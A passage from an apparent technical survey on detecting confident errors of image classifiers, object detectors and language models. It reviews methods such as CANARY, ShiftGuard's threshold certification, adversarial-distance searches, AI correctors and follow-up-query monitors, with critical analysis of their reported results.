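### Indirect evidence about confident errors

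In their subtitle, Shin and Kim say CANARY catches "silent, confident failures", but they give no results for high-confidence predictions alone. Comparing the two metrics provides some indirect evidence, because AURC gives more weight than AUROC to errors among the most trusted predictions. For EfficientNet-B4, CANARY reduced excess AURC by 11% on average, but the share of wrongly ordered pairs (1 − AUROC) by only 5%. This suggests that it moved some of the most trusted errors down the ranking. For ViT-B/16, both reductions were below 1%.

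Trust Score shows the same pattern more strongly. It matched or beat confidence in 130 of the 385 comparisons by excess AURC, but in only 17 by AUROC. So in more than 100 comparisons, it probably had fewer errors among its most trusted predictions but ranked the rest worse. Someone who cares only about confident errors might prefer that trade-off, although a direct comparison at high confidence would be much better evidence.

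No choice of weight lets CANARY detect an error when the image looks typical of the wrong class, because CANARY measures how unusual an image is for its predicted class. If a shirt looks so much like a pullover that its features are typical of pullovers, its distance does not indicate an error. Shin and Kim say this affects only some of the hard images and point to the gains on ImageNet-A, but those gains were modest.

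### ShiftGuard's negative result

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested a simpler distance on ordinary images and found that this distance made error detection worse. The base model, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, misclassified 708 of the 10,000 test images. Gogulapati scaled each feature to the same spread, then measured the distance from an image's features to the average features of its predicted class. These averages came from 931 correctly classified images outside the training set, or about 93 per class.

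Gogulapati then combined the signals with logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, here the probability of an error. One version used confidence and entropy, and another also used the distance. Gogulapati fitted each version on 1,000 further images, 76 of which the classifier had misclassified.

| Score | Error AUROC | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted | Among the 8,000 most trusted | Among the 9,000 most trusted |
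|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.9230 | 8 | 98 | 283 |
| Entropy | 0.9233 | 8 | 98 | 281 |
| Distance | 0.8224 | 48 | 269 | 461 |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.9235 | 8 | 99 | 282 |
| All three | 0.8814 | 34 | 171 | 286 |

Adding the distance lowered the AUROC from 0.9235 to 0.8814. The effect was largest among the predictions a user would trust most, where the number of errors rose from 8 to 34, even though the monitor was meant to catch confident errors. With 9,000 predictions accepted, the difference almost disappeared.

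Gogulapati suggests, without testing it, that the way the signals were combined caused the damage. The published weights support this. If the confidence falls from 0.999 to 0.99, with all the remaining probability on one other class, the reported chance of error becomes ten times as high, but the combined score, measured in log-odds, rises by only 0.38. An increase of one standard deviation in the distance raises the score by 0.59. Most correct predictions have a confidence close to 1, so ordinary variation in distance can easily outweigh the small differences in confidence that rank them usefully.

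The experiment has one author and uses one dataset, one architecture and one training run. Resampling the test images gave a range of 0.035 to 0.049 for the loss in AUROC, so the choice of test images does not explain the loss, but another training run could give a different result. Despite its name, ShiftGuard includes no distribution shift.

### Certifying a threshold

ShiftGuard's other contribution is a worked example of how to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Gogulapati credits Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv with bringing the method to deep networks in 2017. The user sets a target, such as a selective risk of at most 5%, and tries candidate thresholds on labelled calibration images that were not used to build the scores. If a threshold accepts m images and the classifier gets k of them wrong, the observed selective risk is k/m, but the true risk could be higher.

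The *Clopper–Pearson bound* is an upper estimate of the true error rate. It is the rate at which k or fewer errors among m images would have only a small probability δ. The threshold passes if this bound is at or below the target.

A user who tries many thresholds may find one that passes by luck. Gogulapati considered 315 rules, combining five scores, 21 thresholds per score and three calibration set sizes. The Bonferroni correction keeps the total probability of a false guarantee below 5% by giving each rule an equal share of that 5%, so δ = 0.05/315, or about 0.00016.

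The smallest case that can pass has no errors at all. If the true selective risk were 5%, the probability that m accepted predictions are all correct would be 0.95^m. For the rule to pass, this has to be at most 0.00016:

m ≥ ln(0.05/315) / ln(0.95) = 170.6.

So the calibration set must contain at least 171 accepted images with no errors among them. With only one rule to check, 59 would be enough. At the corrected level, certifying a stricter target of 1% takes 871 accepted images without an error, and certifying 0.1% takes 8,744.

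With 250 calibration images, the confidence threshold that passed had accepted 178 images, all correct, which gave a bound of 4.80%. The table shows the coverage on the test set for thresholds certified at 5%:

| Score | 250 calibration images | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Distance | None certified | None certified | 62.0% |
| Confidence, entropy and distance | None certified | 67.7% | 80.6% |

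A poor ranking is especially harmful here, because even a few errors among the accepted calibration images raise the bound. The guarantee is also very conservative. The confidence threshold certified with 250 images had a selective risk of only 0.65% on the test set, so a user could have accepted many more predictions and still met the target.

A certificate limits the average error rate among accepted predictions but does not determine which errors remain. In the first section's example, accepting all 8,000 predictions would easily meet a 5% target, given enough calibration images, but would let through all 80 confident errors. The guarantee also holds only for new images from the same source as the calibration images, so it does not cover distribution shift.

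### How far the two results agree

The CANARY and ShiftGuard results on adding a distance to confidence hardly conflict, although they seem opposite. ShiftGuard's network already ranked its errors well, with an AUROC of 0.923, and by the trend Shin and Kim found, adding a distance should bring almost no gain there. Shin and Kim's own tests on corrupted CIFAR-100 images showed average gains of 0.44 points for one network and 0.11 for another.

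The methods also combine the signals differently. CANARY replaces each confidence with its percentile. This spreads out the crowded values near 1, so a fall from 0.999 to 0.99 can be a large drop in percentile. It then uses the weight that ranks errors best, which can be close to 1. ShiftGuard instead uses logistic regression, which is fitted to give accurate error probabilities. Its three-signal score had a slightly lower calibration error than the version without distance but ranked errors much worse.

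Shin and Kim's redundancy argument does not fully explain ShiftGuard's result, though. A distance that only repeated the confidence would have left the ranking almost unchanged. In ShiftGuard, the rank correlation between distance and confidence-based scores was only about 0.39, so much of the variation in distance was separate from confidence, and most of that separate variation was apparently noise. A single average per class is a crude reference, and comparing an image with many individual examples, as CANARY does, may give a cleaner signal.

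Neither experiment separates the effect of the distance from that of the combination rule. Running ShiftGuard's distance through CANARY's percentiles would be an easy way to separate them. Until then, a user with a strong classifier and familiar data has little reason to add a distance. Adding one is more promising when confidence ranks errors poorly on labelled images, or when the user expects the images to change, provided that the combined score still beats confidence with a tuned temperature.

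### Features from a second model

A monitor can also compare the base model's features with those of a different network. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) does this to predict when YOLOv8, an object detector that draws boxes around the things it finds in an image, will miss a person. These failures are even harder to detect than a classifier's confident errors, because a missed person has no box and therefore no confidence score that a threshold could reject.

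The second network is DINO, a vision transformer that learned general visual features from unlabelled images. Both networks stay fixed while the monitor is trained. The monitor uses DINO's features to help interpret YOLOv8's, which it condenses into a list of 64 numbers. It condenses DINO's features into a second list of the same length. It computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Zimmermann and colleagues trained the monitor to produce a high cosine when YOLOv8 finds every person in an image and a low one when it misses at least one person.

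They chose the angle because two random lists of 64 numbers are usually almost perpendicular, so an image unfamiliar to both networks should produce a warning by default. But a trained network's response to an unfamiliar image is not random, so this is reasonable to hope for but not guaranteed.

For training, they used most of the 64,115 images with people in the COCO training set, which YOLOv8 had also trained on. They set the threshold so that the monitor would wrongly reject 5% of the safe images, then measured what share of the people in the accepted images YOLOv8 found. COCO-O contains images with a different appearance, such as cartoons, sketches, tattoos and scenes in bad weather.

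| Monitor | Learns from labelled failures | People found, COCO | People found, COCO-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.3% | 29.1% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, YOLOv8 features | No | 65.1% | 32.8% |
| Small networks, DINO features | Yes | 69.1% | 30.0% |
| Full monitor, both sets of features | Yes | 84.5% | 34.2% |

On ordinary COCO images, the full monitor performs far better than the nearest-neighbour distance. The distance barely helps, probably because YOLOv8 often misses people in familiar scenes. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is uneven, since the distance was not trained on failures.

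DINO's contribution is less clear. None of the comparisons uses a monitor trained on labelled failures with YOLOv8's features alone, so those features might account for most of the gain. The comparisons also leave out the detector's own confidence scores. YOLOv8 scores even the boxes it does not report, and a box just below the reporting threshold is an obvious sign of a possible missed person. Because an image counts as unsafe if the detector misses even one person, the monitor may partly have learned to reject images of crowds.

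The monitor that uses DINO's features alone is the relevant one for black-box access, because DINO needs only the image. It raised the share of people found by about five percentage points on COCO and by one on COCO-O.

Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that the full monitor achieves 85% on both familiar and new kinds of image, but their own results show only 34.2% on COCO-O. That is 1.4 points above the nearest-neighbour distance, which did better than the monitor on sketches. The monitor's ranking of images carried over better than its threshold. Its AUROC for separating unsafe images from safe ones was 0.803 on COCO-O, down from 0.929 on COCO but well above the distance's 0.689. Averaged over all thresholds, YOLOv8 found 55.8% of the people in the accepted COCO-O images. A stricter threshold would therefore have caught many more of the failures, but choosing it would have required labelled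 images of the new kind.

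## Finding enough confident errors to train and test a monitor

Nearly every monitor described so far needs labelled errors of the base model, either for training or for tuning a setting. An accurate model makes few errors, and only some of those are confident. Suppose 80% of inputs get a confidence of about 0.99 and 1% of those predictions are wrong. Confident errors then occur on 0.8% of all inputs. Labelling 12,500 randomly chosen inputs would find 100 of them on average, and a 95% chance of finding at least 100 requires labelling about 14,600. At a minute per label, 12,500 labels take more than 200 hours. Labelling only the confident predictions would reduce that time by a fifth.

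| Error rate among confident predictions | Labels for 100 confident errors, all inputs | Labels, confident predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12,500 | 10,000 |
| 0.3% | 41,700 | 33,300 |
| 0.1% | 125,000 | 100,000 |

Testing a monitor requires confident errors that were not used to train it, and enough of them to estimate its catch rate precisely. If a monitor catches 50 of the 100 confident errors in a test set, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 40% to 60%. If it catches 10 of 20, the interval runs from 27% to 73%, which is too wide to tell a good monitor from a poor one.

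Rare classes make the problem much worse. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) gives the example of a classifier that looks for hate speech on web pages, fewer than 0.1% of which contain any. If the classifier correctly labels 95% of the pages in each class, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that it labeled harmless.

### Training errors or held-out errors

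Training a monitor on the base model's errors on its own training data, as Lahoti and colleagues did for Risk Advisor, requires no labels beyond those the developers already have and takes no data away from the base model. But customers rarely have access to these errors, and a model that fits its training data closely makes few of them.

Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, report both accuracies for three small classifiers, which allows a rough count of the errors:

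| Dataset | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training errors | Test errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang04 (film sentences) | 98% | 81% | 80 of 4,000 | 950 of 5,000 |
| Phoneme (speech sounds) | 81% | 81% | 646 of 3,400 | 380 of 2,000 |
| Yeast (proteins) | 92% | 74% | 12 of 150 | 127 of 490 |

The researchers deliberately biased the training sets, which widened the gaps, so ordinary classifiers would show smaller gaps. The phoneme classifier has no gap, and its training errors would be a reasonable source of labels.

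The classifier's errors on its training data may also differ from its errors on new inputs. When a flexible network has fitted almost all its training data, the few examples it still gets wrong are likely to include many mislabeled ones, and a monitor can learn little about new inputs from those. The network's confidence is also less reliable on new inputs than on its training data. If predictions made with 0.99 confidence are almost always right on the training data, a monitor trained on that data will underestimate how often such predictions are wrong in use.

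Held-out errors avoid these problems, but collecting them requires labeled data that the base model was not trained on. Scholz and colleagues held out images from the base model's training set, which probably made the base model worse. A customer who buys a finished classifier has to label new data instead, which costs more, but the data can come from the place where the classifier will be used. Developers could also train several copies of the model, each without one part of the data, and record each copy's errors on the part left out of its training. This uses every label for both training and finding errors, but the errors come from the copies rather than the base model.

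If the classifier still makes many errors on its training data, the monitor can be trained on either that data or held-out data. If it makes few, held-out data are better when there are enough of them, but the ConfidNet results showed that a small held-out set can be worse than the training data. Either way, the monitor's test set has to be held out.

### Paying people to find errors

If random labelling is too slow, a user can search for confident errors directly. Researchers call these errors *unknown unknowns* because the model's output shows no sign of uncertainty about them. Attenberg and colleagues paid workers on an online job platform to find web pages that a classifier would get wrong, with a bonus of up to 50 cents that rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

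The researchers needed several attempts to design the task. At first, workers had to wait for other people to check their finds, so they couldn't tell whether they were doing well. Once they could see the classifier's answer immediately, they mostly submitted harmless pages that it had flagged, because those were easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. The researchers then split the search into two tasks, one for each kind of error.

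The hate speech classifier was wrong on 27% of the pages workers submitted, compared with 9% of a random sample spread evenly over all levels of confidence. For an adult content classifier, the figures were 25% and 16%. The classifier had been completely confident in about a quarter of the errors that workers found, whereas it had been nearly undecided on most of its errors in the random sample. These rates overstate the workers' efficiency, since they could check the classifier's answer before submitting a page and discard pages it got right. The number of pages they looked at is unknown.

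*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) gives workers more guidance than earlier projects did. It learns simple rules that approximate the model's confident predictions, then challenges workers to find cases that contradict a rule. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a public contest in 2020 to find photographs that leading image classifiers got wrong.

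### Searching with an algorithm

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, described what they believed was the first algorithm for finding a classifier's confident errors. People label only the inputs that the algorithm selects. In the paper's main example, a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs, but all the dogs in its training data are black and none of the cats are. It therefore relies on colour and confidently labels white dogs as cats.

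The search covers unlabelled inputs that the classifier assigns to one chosen class, such as "cat", with a confidence above 0.65. It works in two steps:

1. It groups inputs that have similar features and similar confidence.
2. It repeatedly picks a group, draws a random input from it and asks a person for the label. It favours groups where it has found many errors so far, but also tries groups it has rarely sampled. This is a *multi-armed bandit* method, named after a gambler who has to choose between slot machines with unknown payouts.

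On the pet photographs, the search concentrated on a group of white chihuahuas until none were left, then moved on. It rarely sampled a group of white cats, which contained few errors. It found errors more efficiently than labelling inputs at random or labelling the least confident predictions first, though it was allowed to label a fifth of the inputs in the search.

Lakkaraju and colleagues say that for a search to succeed, the errors must cluster instead of occurring at random, and the available features must describe the clusters. If either condition fails, no method can beat a blind search. A monitor that learns from features depends on the same conditions.

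A search that favours places where it has already found errors tends to find the same kind of error repeatedly. In tests reported in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018), most of the first images the bandit method found were of similar tabby cats near a cage. Bansal and Weld instead score each new error by how many inputs resemble it more than they resemble any error already found, so the first error of a new kind scores far higher than another tabby near a cage. By this measure, their search did 24% to 46% better than the bandit method on four datasets, but the bandit method was not designed to maximise it.

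### Only unexpected errors reveal a defect

A classifier that is 0.7 confident should be wrong 30% of the time, so finding 30 errors among 100 predictions made at that confidence shows only that the confidence was accurate. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, made this objection to the earlier searches, which rewarded any error made with confidence above 0.65. They found that labelling the least confident predictions scored higher on Bansal and Weld's measure than the search designed for that measure.

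They proposed the *standardized discovery ratio*, which compares the errors found with the errors that the confidence implies:

ratio = (errors found) / (sum of 1 − confidence over all labelled predictions)

If a search finds 30 errors in 100 predictions made with 0.7 confidence, the ratio of observed to expected errors is 1. Finding only 5 errors in 100 predictions made with 0.99 confidence gives a ratio of 5, because just one error was expected.

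This ratio helps show whether a monitor can work. In the first section's example, 200 of the 8,000 predictions at 0.99 had a 20% probability of error. A random sample of the 8,000 would have a ratio of about 1, because the model is calibrated. A search that labelled 50 of the 200 risky inputs would find about 10 errors where the confidence implies 0.5, a ratio of 20. If a search achieves a much higher ratio than random sampling at the same confidence, inputs of equal confidence must differ in their error rates, and there is a difference for a monitor to learn. If random sampling also has a high ratio, the model is overconfident on average, and recalibration is the obvious first step. A search with a ratio of 1 is less conclusive, because it may have missed the risky inputs.

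Maurer and Bennette also designed a search. After each label, it fits a logistic regression that predicts errors from the input's features and the classifier's confidence, so the search builds a small monitor as it runs. The reward for an error at confidence c is ln(1/(1 − c)), which is 1.2 at 0.7 and 4.6 at 0.99. A penalty for the average distance between the inputs and their nearest known error favors a search that spreads out.

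The experiments gave each search 100 labels on samples of 1,000 inputs. On two sets of film sentences, where the classifiers were most overconfident at low confidence, all the searches had similar ratios. On pet photographs, the new search's median ratio was 1.2 times that of Bansal and Weld's search and 1.6 times that of the bandit method.

### Measuring how fragile a prediction is

A search that learns from errors has nothing to go on until it finds one. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, avoid this problem by ranking all the images before anyone labels them. They measure how much an image has to change before the classifier changes its answer:

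1. For each unlabelled image, an algorithm called the Boundary Attack looks for a slightly altered copy that the classifier puts in a different class. It starts with a heavily altered copy and takes random steps back towards the original, keeping only copies that still get a different answer. It needs only the predicted class, so black-box access is enough.
2. The average change per pixel measures the size of the alteration.
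3. A smooth curve fitted to all the images gives the usual size of the alteration at each level of confidence.
4. The *adversarial distance* is the actual size minus the usual size. A person labels the images with the lowest values.

Other researchers use such alterations to attack classifiers, but here they are used only to measure how easily a prediction changes. The original image is the test case and the one a person labels, so it does not matter whether a person would notice the alteration. A prediction that changes more easily than others of the same confidence may depend on a superficial pattern that a small alteration can destroy, such as light colours in the "cat" class.

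Bennette and colleagues tested the search 1,000 times on each of three image sets. Every search could label 50 of 2,000 images, all with a confidence above 0.65. The researchers first recalibrated the classifiers with temperature scaling, so that the search would find more than plain miscalibration. On photographs of cats and dogs, the search's first 20 labels revealed four times as many errors as the classifier's confidence implied, and the ratio was still above 2 after 50 labels. The other searches, including random sampling, stayed close to 1. The errors were mostly dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds, which fits the researchers' removal of black cats from the training data.

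The classifier made more errors on images chosen by adversarial distance than on randomly chosen ones, though its confidence was about the same on both. Its error rate therefore varied among predictions of similar confidence, and adversarial distance captured some of that variation without labels. This is good evidence that a monitor could help.

On photographs of faces, even the other searches had ratios of nearly 2. The classifier had trained on colour images and was tested on grey ones, which made it overconfident on average, so only the adversarial search's lead over random sampling is evidence about a monitor. The researchers had also planted a defect in each experiment, through missing cats, grey images or overlong training, and a model without such a defect might have fewer confident errors to find. A confidence of 0.65 is low for a choice between two classes, and the results do not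 show how well the search works near 0.99.

The method needs few labels but many queries, because it runs the Boundary Attack on every image in the search. A user could also apply the same measure as a monitor that rejects fragile predictions during deployment, but every input would then require many queries. The experiments do not test this use.

### Beyond images

The 2021 paper extends the method to any classifier with numerical inputs. Bennette and colleagues generate 50,000 artificial inputs that cover the range of the real data, send them to the black box and train a neural network to predict the black box's confidence. They then use the network's gradients to change each input in small steps that lower the confidence, until the black box assigns a different class. The rest of the method stays the same.

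Each search could label 50 of 250 inputs, and the researchers repeated it 100 times. The ratio was about 1 on film sentences, where the classifier was hardly overconfident and all the other searches had ratios below 1. On speech sounds, it quickly reached about 2 and stayed there. On the yeast data, where the classifier was badly overconfident at high confidence, every search had a ratio above 1, and the adversarial search had the highest.

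Maurer and Bennette's search also reached 2 on speech sounds, but only after it had found enough errors to fit its logistic regression. Bennette and colleagues therefore suggest starting with the adversarial search, which finds errors early, and then training an error model on those errors. They expect the imitation network to work less well on data with many features, and the three datasets had ten or fewer.

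### Why found errors are a biased sample

The errors a search finds are convenient training examples, but they differ from the errors a monitor will meet in use. Suppose a classifier makes 60 confident errors on dogs with light fur and 40 on dogs behind bars, and a search finds 45 of the first kind and 5 of the second. A monitor that flags every light-fur error and no others would catch 90% of the errors found, but only 60% of all the errors.

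Attenberg and colleagues saw a real case of this. They trained a model on the pages that their workers had found to separate missed pages from false alarms. It did well on other pages the workers had found, so these errors followed patterns. But it did poorly on errors from the random sample, and a model trained on the random sample did poorly on the workers' finds. (Even the good result is only indirect evidence for monitoring, because the model separated two kinds of error from each other, not errors from correct predictions.)

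A search also distorts the error rate. If it finds errors at four times the usual rate, a monitor trained on its results will overestimate the probability of error and reject too many predictions. Weighting each example by one divided by its probability of selection can correct for uneven sampling. This works if a user labels every uncertain prediction and a random tenth of the confident ones, for example, but not if the user labels only the inputs the search ranks highest, because the other inputs have no chance of selection and weighting can't account for them.

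Bennette and colleagues found that for every search method, including the bandit, the labelled inputs were spread about as widely as a random sample. This is somewhat reassuring, but they measured the spread of all labelled inputs, not just the errors, and they used distances between raw pixels, which are a poor measure of how photographs differ in content.

A sensible way to divide a labelling budget is to use part of it to search for training examples and the rest to label a random sample for estimating error rates and testing the monitor. The sample can be drawn only from confident predictions if no others are of interest.

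### AI correctors

Other researchers try to work with very few errors. Since 2016, Alexander Gorban, Ivan Tyukin and colleagues have studied "AI correctors", small devices that are added to a fixed model and recognise its errors from its internal features. Their early work relied on the fact that random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

Suppose every input has a feature vector of length 1 that points in a random direction. We take one known error and reject every input whose vector is within 60 degrees of it. With 10 features, this rejects nearly 600 of 10,000 correct predictions. With 100 features, it rejects about one in 20 million, so it would almost certainly reject none of the 10,000. With enough features, a flat boundary learned from one error can therefore reject that error without rejecting any correct predictions.

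But if the next error also points in a random direction, the rule has the same one-in-20-million chance of catching it. A corrector helps with new errors only if they resemble old ones, which is the clustering condition again. Real features also vary in far fewer directions than there are features. In an experiment described below, 14 directions accounted for 99.87% of the variance in a network's 512 features.

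Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues (2024), in *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees*, drop the assumption of high dimension. Their corrector reduces the features to one score for each predicted class, where a low score is suspect. The user chooses a share Δ, such as 0.95, and the corrector sets its threshold so that it rejects that share of the known errors. For a class with M known errors, they prove that the probability of rejecting a new error is at least

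the maximum over ε of (Δ − ε)(1 − 2 exp(−2Mε²)).

Here ε allows for the difference between the known errors and all possible ones. With Δ = 0.95 and 100 known errors, the guarantee is about 78%. Raising it to 90% takes roughly 1,450 errors for that one class.

The bound could be tighter. A new error is equally likely to take any of the 101 positions in a ranking with the 100 known ones. The corrector rejects it if it takes one of the lowest 95, so the probability of rejection is at least 95/101, or 94%. Like the theorem's bound, this one is for the average over all the samples a user might have drawn, and the rate for a particular sample may be lower.

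The guarantee has several conditions:

- The labelled examples must come from the same source as the inputs in use.
- Neither the base model nor its features may depend on those examples.
- The user must choose the scoring function without looking at those examples, so learning a good one requires a second labelled set.
- Every predicted class must include both errors and correct predictions.

The corrector must also accept correct predictions. Random scores satisfy the guarantee by rejecting about 95% of all predictions, including correct ones. The theorem's second bound, on how many correct predictions the corrector accepts, would reveal this problem, but the user can compute it only after scoring correct predictions from labelled data.

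Tyukin and colleagues tested the corrector on a network that sorted photographs of broken Roman pottery into five types of vessel. The network misclassified 2,012 of the 3,540 labelled images available for the corrector, so errors were plentiful. On separate test images, the network was right about 42% of the time. The corrector accepted only 18% of the network's predictions, and 69% of those were right. The paper reports no comparison with a confidence threshold.

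For two of the five predicted classes, the corrector accepted more test errors than the theorem allows. Tyukin and colleagues attribute this to the small number of test errors, 12 and 15. That is plausible for the class with 12 errors, but less so for the class with 15. There the bound allows the corrector to accept 46% of errors, and it accepted 11 of 15. At a 46% acceptance rate, it would accept at least that many only about 3% of the time. The excess may also have occurred because the experiment broke a condition of the theorem. Labelled data were so limited that the researchers used the same images to build the scoring function and to set the threshold.

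### Choosing a threshold for unknown threats

A monitor that ranks errors well still needs a threshold, and a threshold certified on familiar data, as in ShiftGuard, has no guarantee under distribution shift. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a user can choose a good threshold without knowing what kind of unusual input will arrive.

They combined three image datasets, two networks and four scores, including plain confidence, into 24 monitors. Each faced nine threats separately: three sets of images from new classes, three kinds of altered image (brighter, pixelated or blurred) and three adversarial attacks. The test data always mixed ordinary images with one threat, and the goal was to reject the base model's errors. The researchers set the threshold on four different collections:

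| Data for choosing the threshold | What it represents |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | No knowledge of threats |
| Ordinary images and the threat in the test | The user knows what to expect |
| Ordinary images and the other eight threats | The user prepares for threats in general |
| Ordinary images and all nine threats | The user includes the right threat among many |

Knowing the threat in advance gave the best thresholds. Without that knowledge, setting them on ordinary images alone worked better than adding the other eight threats. Once those eight were included, adding the right one made no significant difference. Dang and colleagues suggest that a mixture of unrelated threats spreads the scores too widely. Some altered images look strange but the network still classifies them correctly, while some attacks cause errors on images that look normal, so the best threshold for the mixture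 doesn't suit any single threat.

The statistical tests compare ranks, so they show which collection works better but not by how much. None of the four scores is a trained error predictor. Such a predictor would also have to learn from data that lack the threat, so it might be affected even more.

The result also depends on how the user chooses the threshold. Dang and colleagues first maximised F1, the harmonic mean of the share of errors rejected and the share of rejections that are errors. In 116 of 864 experiments, the monitor then rejected everything. They next tried F1 on a rebalanced sample, which catches more errors, and the *g-mean*, which accepts more correct predictions. The g-mean is the square root of the product of the share of errors rejected and the share of correct predictions accepted. They recommend it when the threat is unknown.

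But neither measure accounts for how bad an error is compared with a rejection, or how rare errors are. In the first section's example, the monitor caught half of the 80 errors and accepted 98% of the correct predictions, for a g-mean of 0.70. A threshold that rejected more inputs, catching 80% of the errors and accepting 80% of the correct predictions, would raise the g-mean to 0.80. If an error is twenty times as bad as a rejection, however, it would also raise the total loss from about 998 to 1,968, which is more than the 1,600 from using no monitor. A user who knows how bad an error is compared with a rejection should choose the threshold that minimises the expected loss, and needs a random sample of labelled inputs to estimate that loss.

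## Predicting the errors of language models

At each point in a text, a language model computes the probability of every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word. It acts as a classifier when the prompt limits the answers, as in "Is this expression figurative or literal? Answer i or l." Suppose the model gives "i" a probability of 0.60 and "l" 0.15, with the remaining 0.25 on tokens that are neither answer. Rescaling the two probabilities to sum to one gives 0.80 and 0.20, so the model predicts "figurative" with a confidence of 0.80. A threshold on this confidence works as it does for an image classifier, and a monitor can outperform the threshold only if inputs with the same confidence have different error rates.

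Open questions do not fit this pattern. The probability of one answer is split among wordings such as "Paris", "It is Paris" and "The capital is Paris", so no single number in the output is the model's confidence. Someone also has to judge whether the answer is right. Models that write out their reasoning before choosing a label fall in between. The reasoning has often determined the label by the time the model reaches it, so a high probability may show only that the label agrees with the reasoning.

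### What a paid interface reveals

Many users have only black-box access to a language model, through a paid interface. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, obtained the log-probabilities of the five most probable tokens from OpenAI's interface for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. These are usually enough to compute the model's confidence when there are only a few possible answers. Some other interfaces return only text.

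A user who gets only text can estimate a model's confidence by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but this measure is crude for confident errors. Twenty samples all agree 82% of the time if the model's true confidence is 0.99 and 98% of the time if it is 0.999, so they usually can't distinguish the two cases.

### Reading the question for signs of trouble

Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, try to predict a language model's errors before it answers, using that model's own *surprisal* at the tokens of the question. Surprisal is −log₂ of the probability the model gave a token, so a token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits.

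The method also uses three other quantities. The first is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token. The second is the surprisal plus a penalty for spreading the probability widely. The third measures how much each token helps the model predict the one after it, by removing the token and computing how much the next one's log-probability changes.

A small classifier, either a logistic regression or a neural network with two hidden layers, takes the mean and maximum of each quantity over the sentence as input. It is trained on 80% of the questions, labeled by whether the language model got them wrong, and tested on the remaining 20%. A second version adds measurements of the phrase in question and the words around it. For example, one feature records whether surprisal falls steadily through the phrase, because an idiom's wording is fixed and its later words should be easy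 to predict from the earlier ones.

Mi and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on five datasets of idioms, metaphors and metonymy (such as "Washington" for the American government). They compared their features with three simpler summaries of the input likelihoods. The table shows the neural network's F1 scores for finding errors on the idiom dataset. The last column shows the F1 of a monitor that flags every answer, which is 2e/(1 + e), where e is the error rate.

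| Base model | Accuracy | Best simple summary | Sentence features | With phrase features | Flag everything (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.7% | 85.3 | 84.8 | 81.9 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.1% | 76.2 | 78.0 | 76.2 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8% | 0 | 41.3 | 50.0 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.3% | 0 | 27.0 | 42.6 | 38.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.7% | 0 | 5.7 | 27.6 | 28.0 |

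The simple summaries may still carry some signal despite their F1 scores of zero, which Mi and colleagues take as a sign that such summaries are too blunt. An F1 of zero means only that the classifier caught no errors at its chosen cut-off. When most answers are correct, a weak signal rarely raises the estimated error probability above the cut-off, so the classifier flags nothing, even if it ranks errors as somewhat more suspect than correct answers. The error AUROC, unlike F1, would measure that ranking.

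High F1 scores can mislead when a model is usually wrong, because flagging every answer also scores well. On one metonymy dataset, Llama-3.2-1B was right only 2.2% of the time, and a simple summary of the likelihoods reached an F1 of 98.9, exactly what flagging everything would give. For the three largest models, the neural network with phrase features clearly beat flagging everything in only two of 15 comparisons. Results for the 3-billion-parameter model are better evidence that the likelihoods contain information about errors, because its sentence features scored 17 points above flagging everything. But the average log-probability of the input, one of the simple summaries, did almost as well.

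The experiment also does not show whether the method beats a confidence threshold. A threshold would use the probability that the model gives to its answer, "i" or "l", and the comparison leaves that out. The simple summary with "confidence" in its name instead averages the model's highest next-token probability over the words of the *input*.

Mi and colleagues describe the method as suitable for models behind an interface, but they did not test any closed models. The method requires the probability of every input token, and calculating the entropy requires probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so an interface that gives probabilities for only five tokens per position would not be enough. The phrase features also require knowing which phrase might cause an error. In most of these tests the question identifies that phrase, but ordinary prompts rarely do.

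### Asking the model about its answer

Sam and colleagues get more information out of a black box by questioning it further. Their method, QueRE, works as follows:

1. The language model answers the original question.
2. The user appends one follow-up question to the exchange, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" or "Are you able to explain your answer?", and records the probability of "yes". This is repeated separately for about 50 questions, most of which GPT-4 wrote.
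3. The list of probabilities, together with the model's probabilities for the possible answers, goes into a linear classifier. It learns from labelled examples to predict whether the original answer is correct.

If a model tends to answer "yes" when asked whether it can explain a wrong answer, the classifier can give that "yes" a negative weight. Sam and colleagues also tried replacing the follow-up questions with unrelated text. This generally worked less well but still provided useful information, so the method does not depend on the model recognizing its own mistakes.

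The main test on classification covered five datasets. These are the error AUROCs for GPT-4o-mini:

| Dataset | Answer probabilities | Five most probable tokens | QueRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.673 | 0.769 | 0.778 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.602 | 0.615 | 0.700 |
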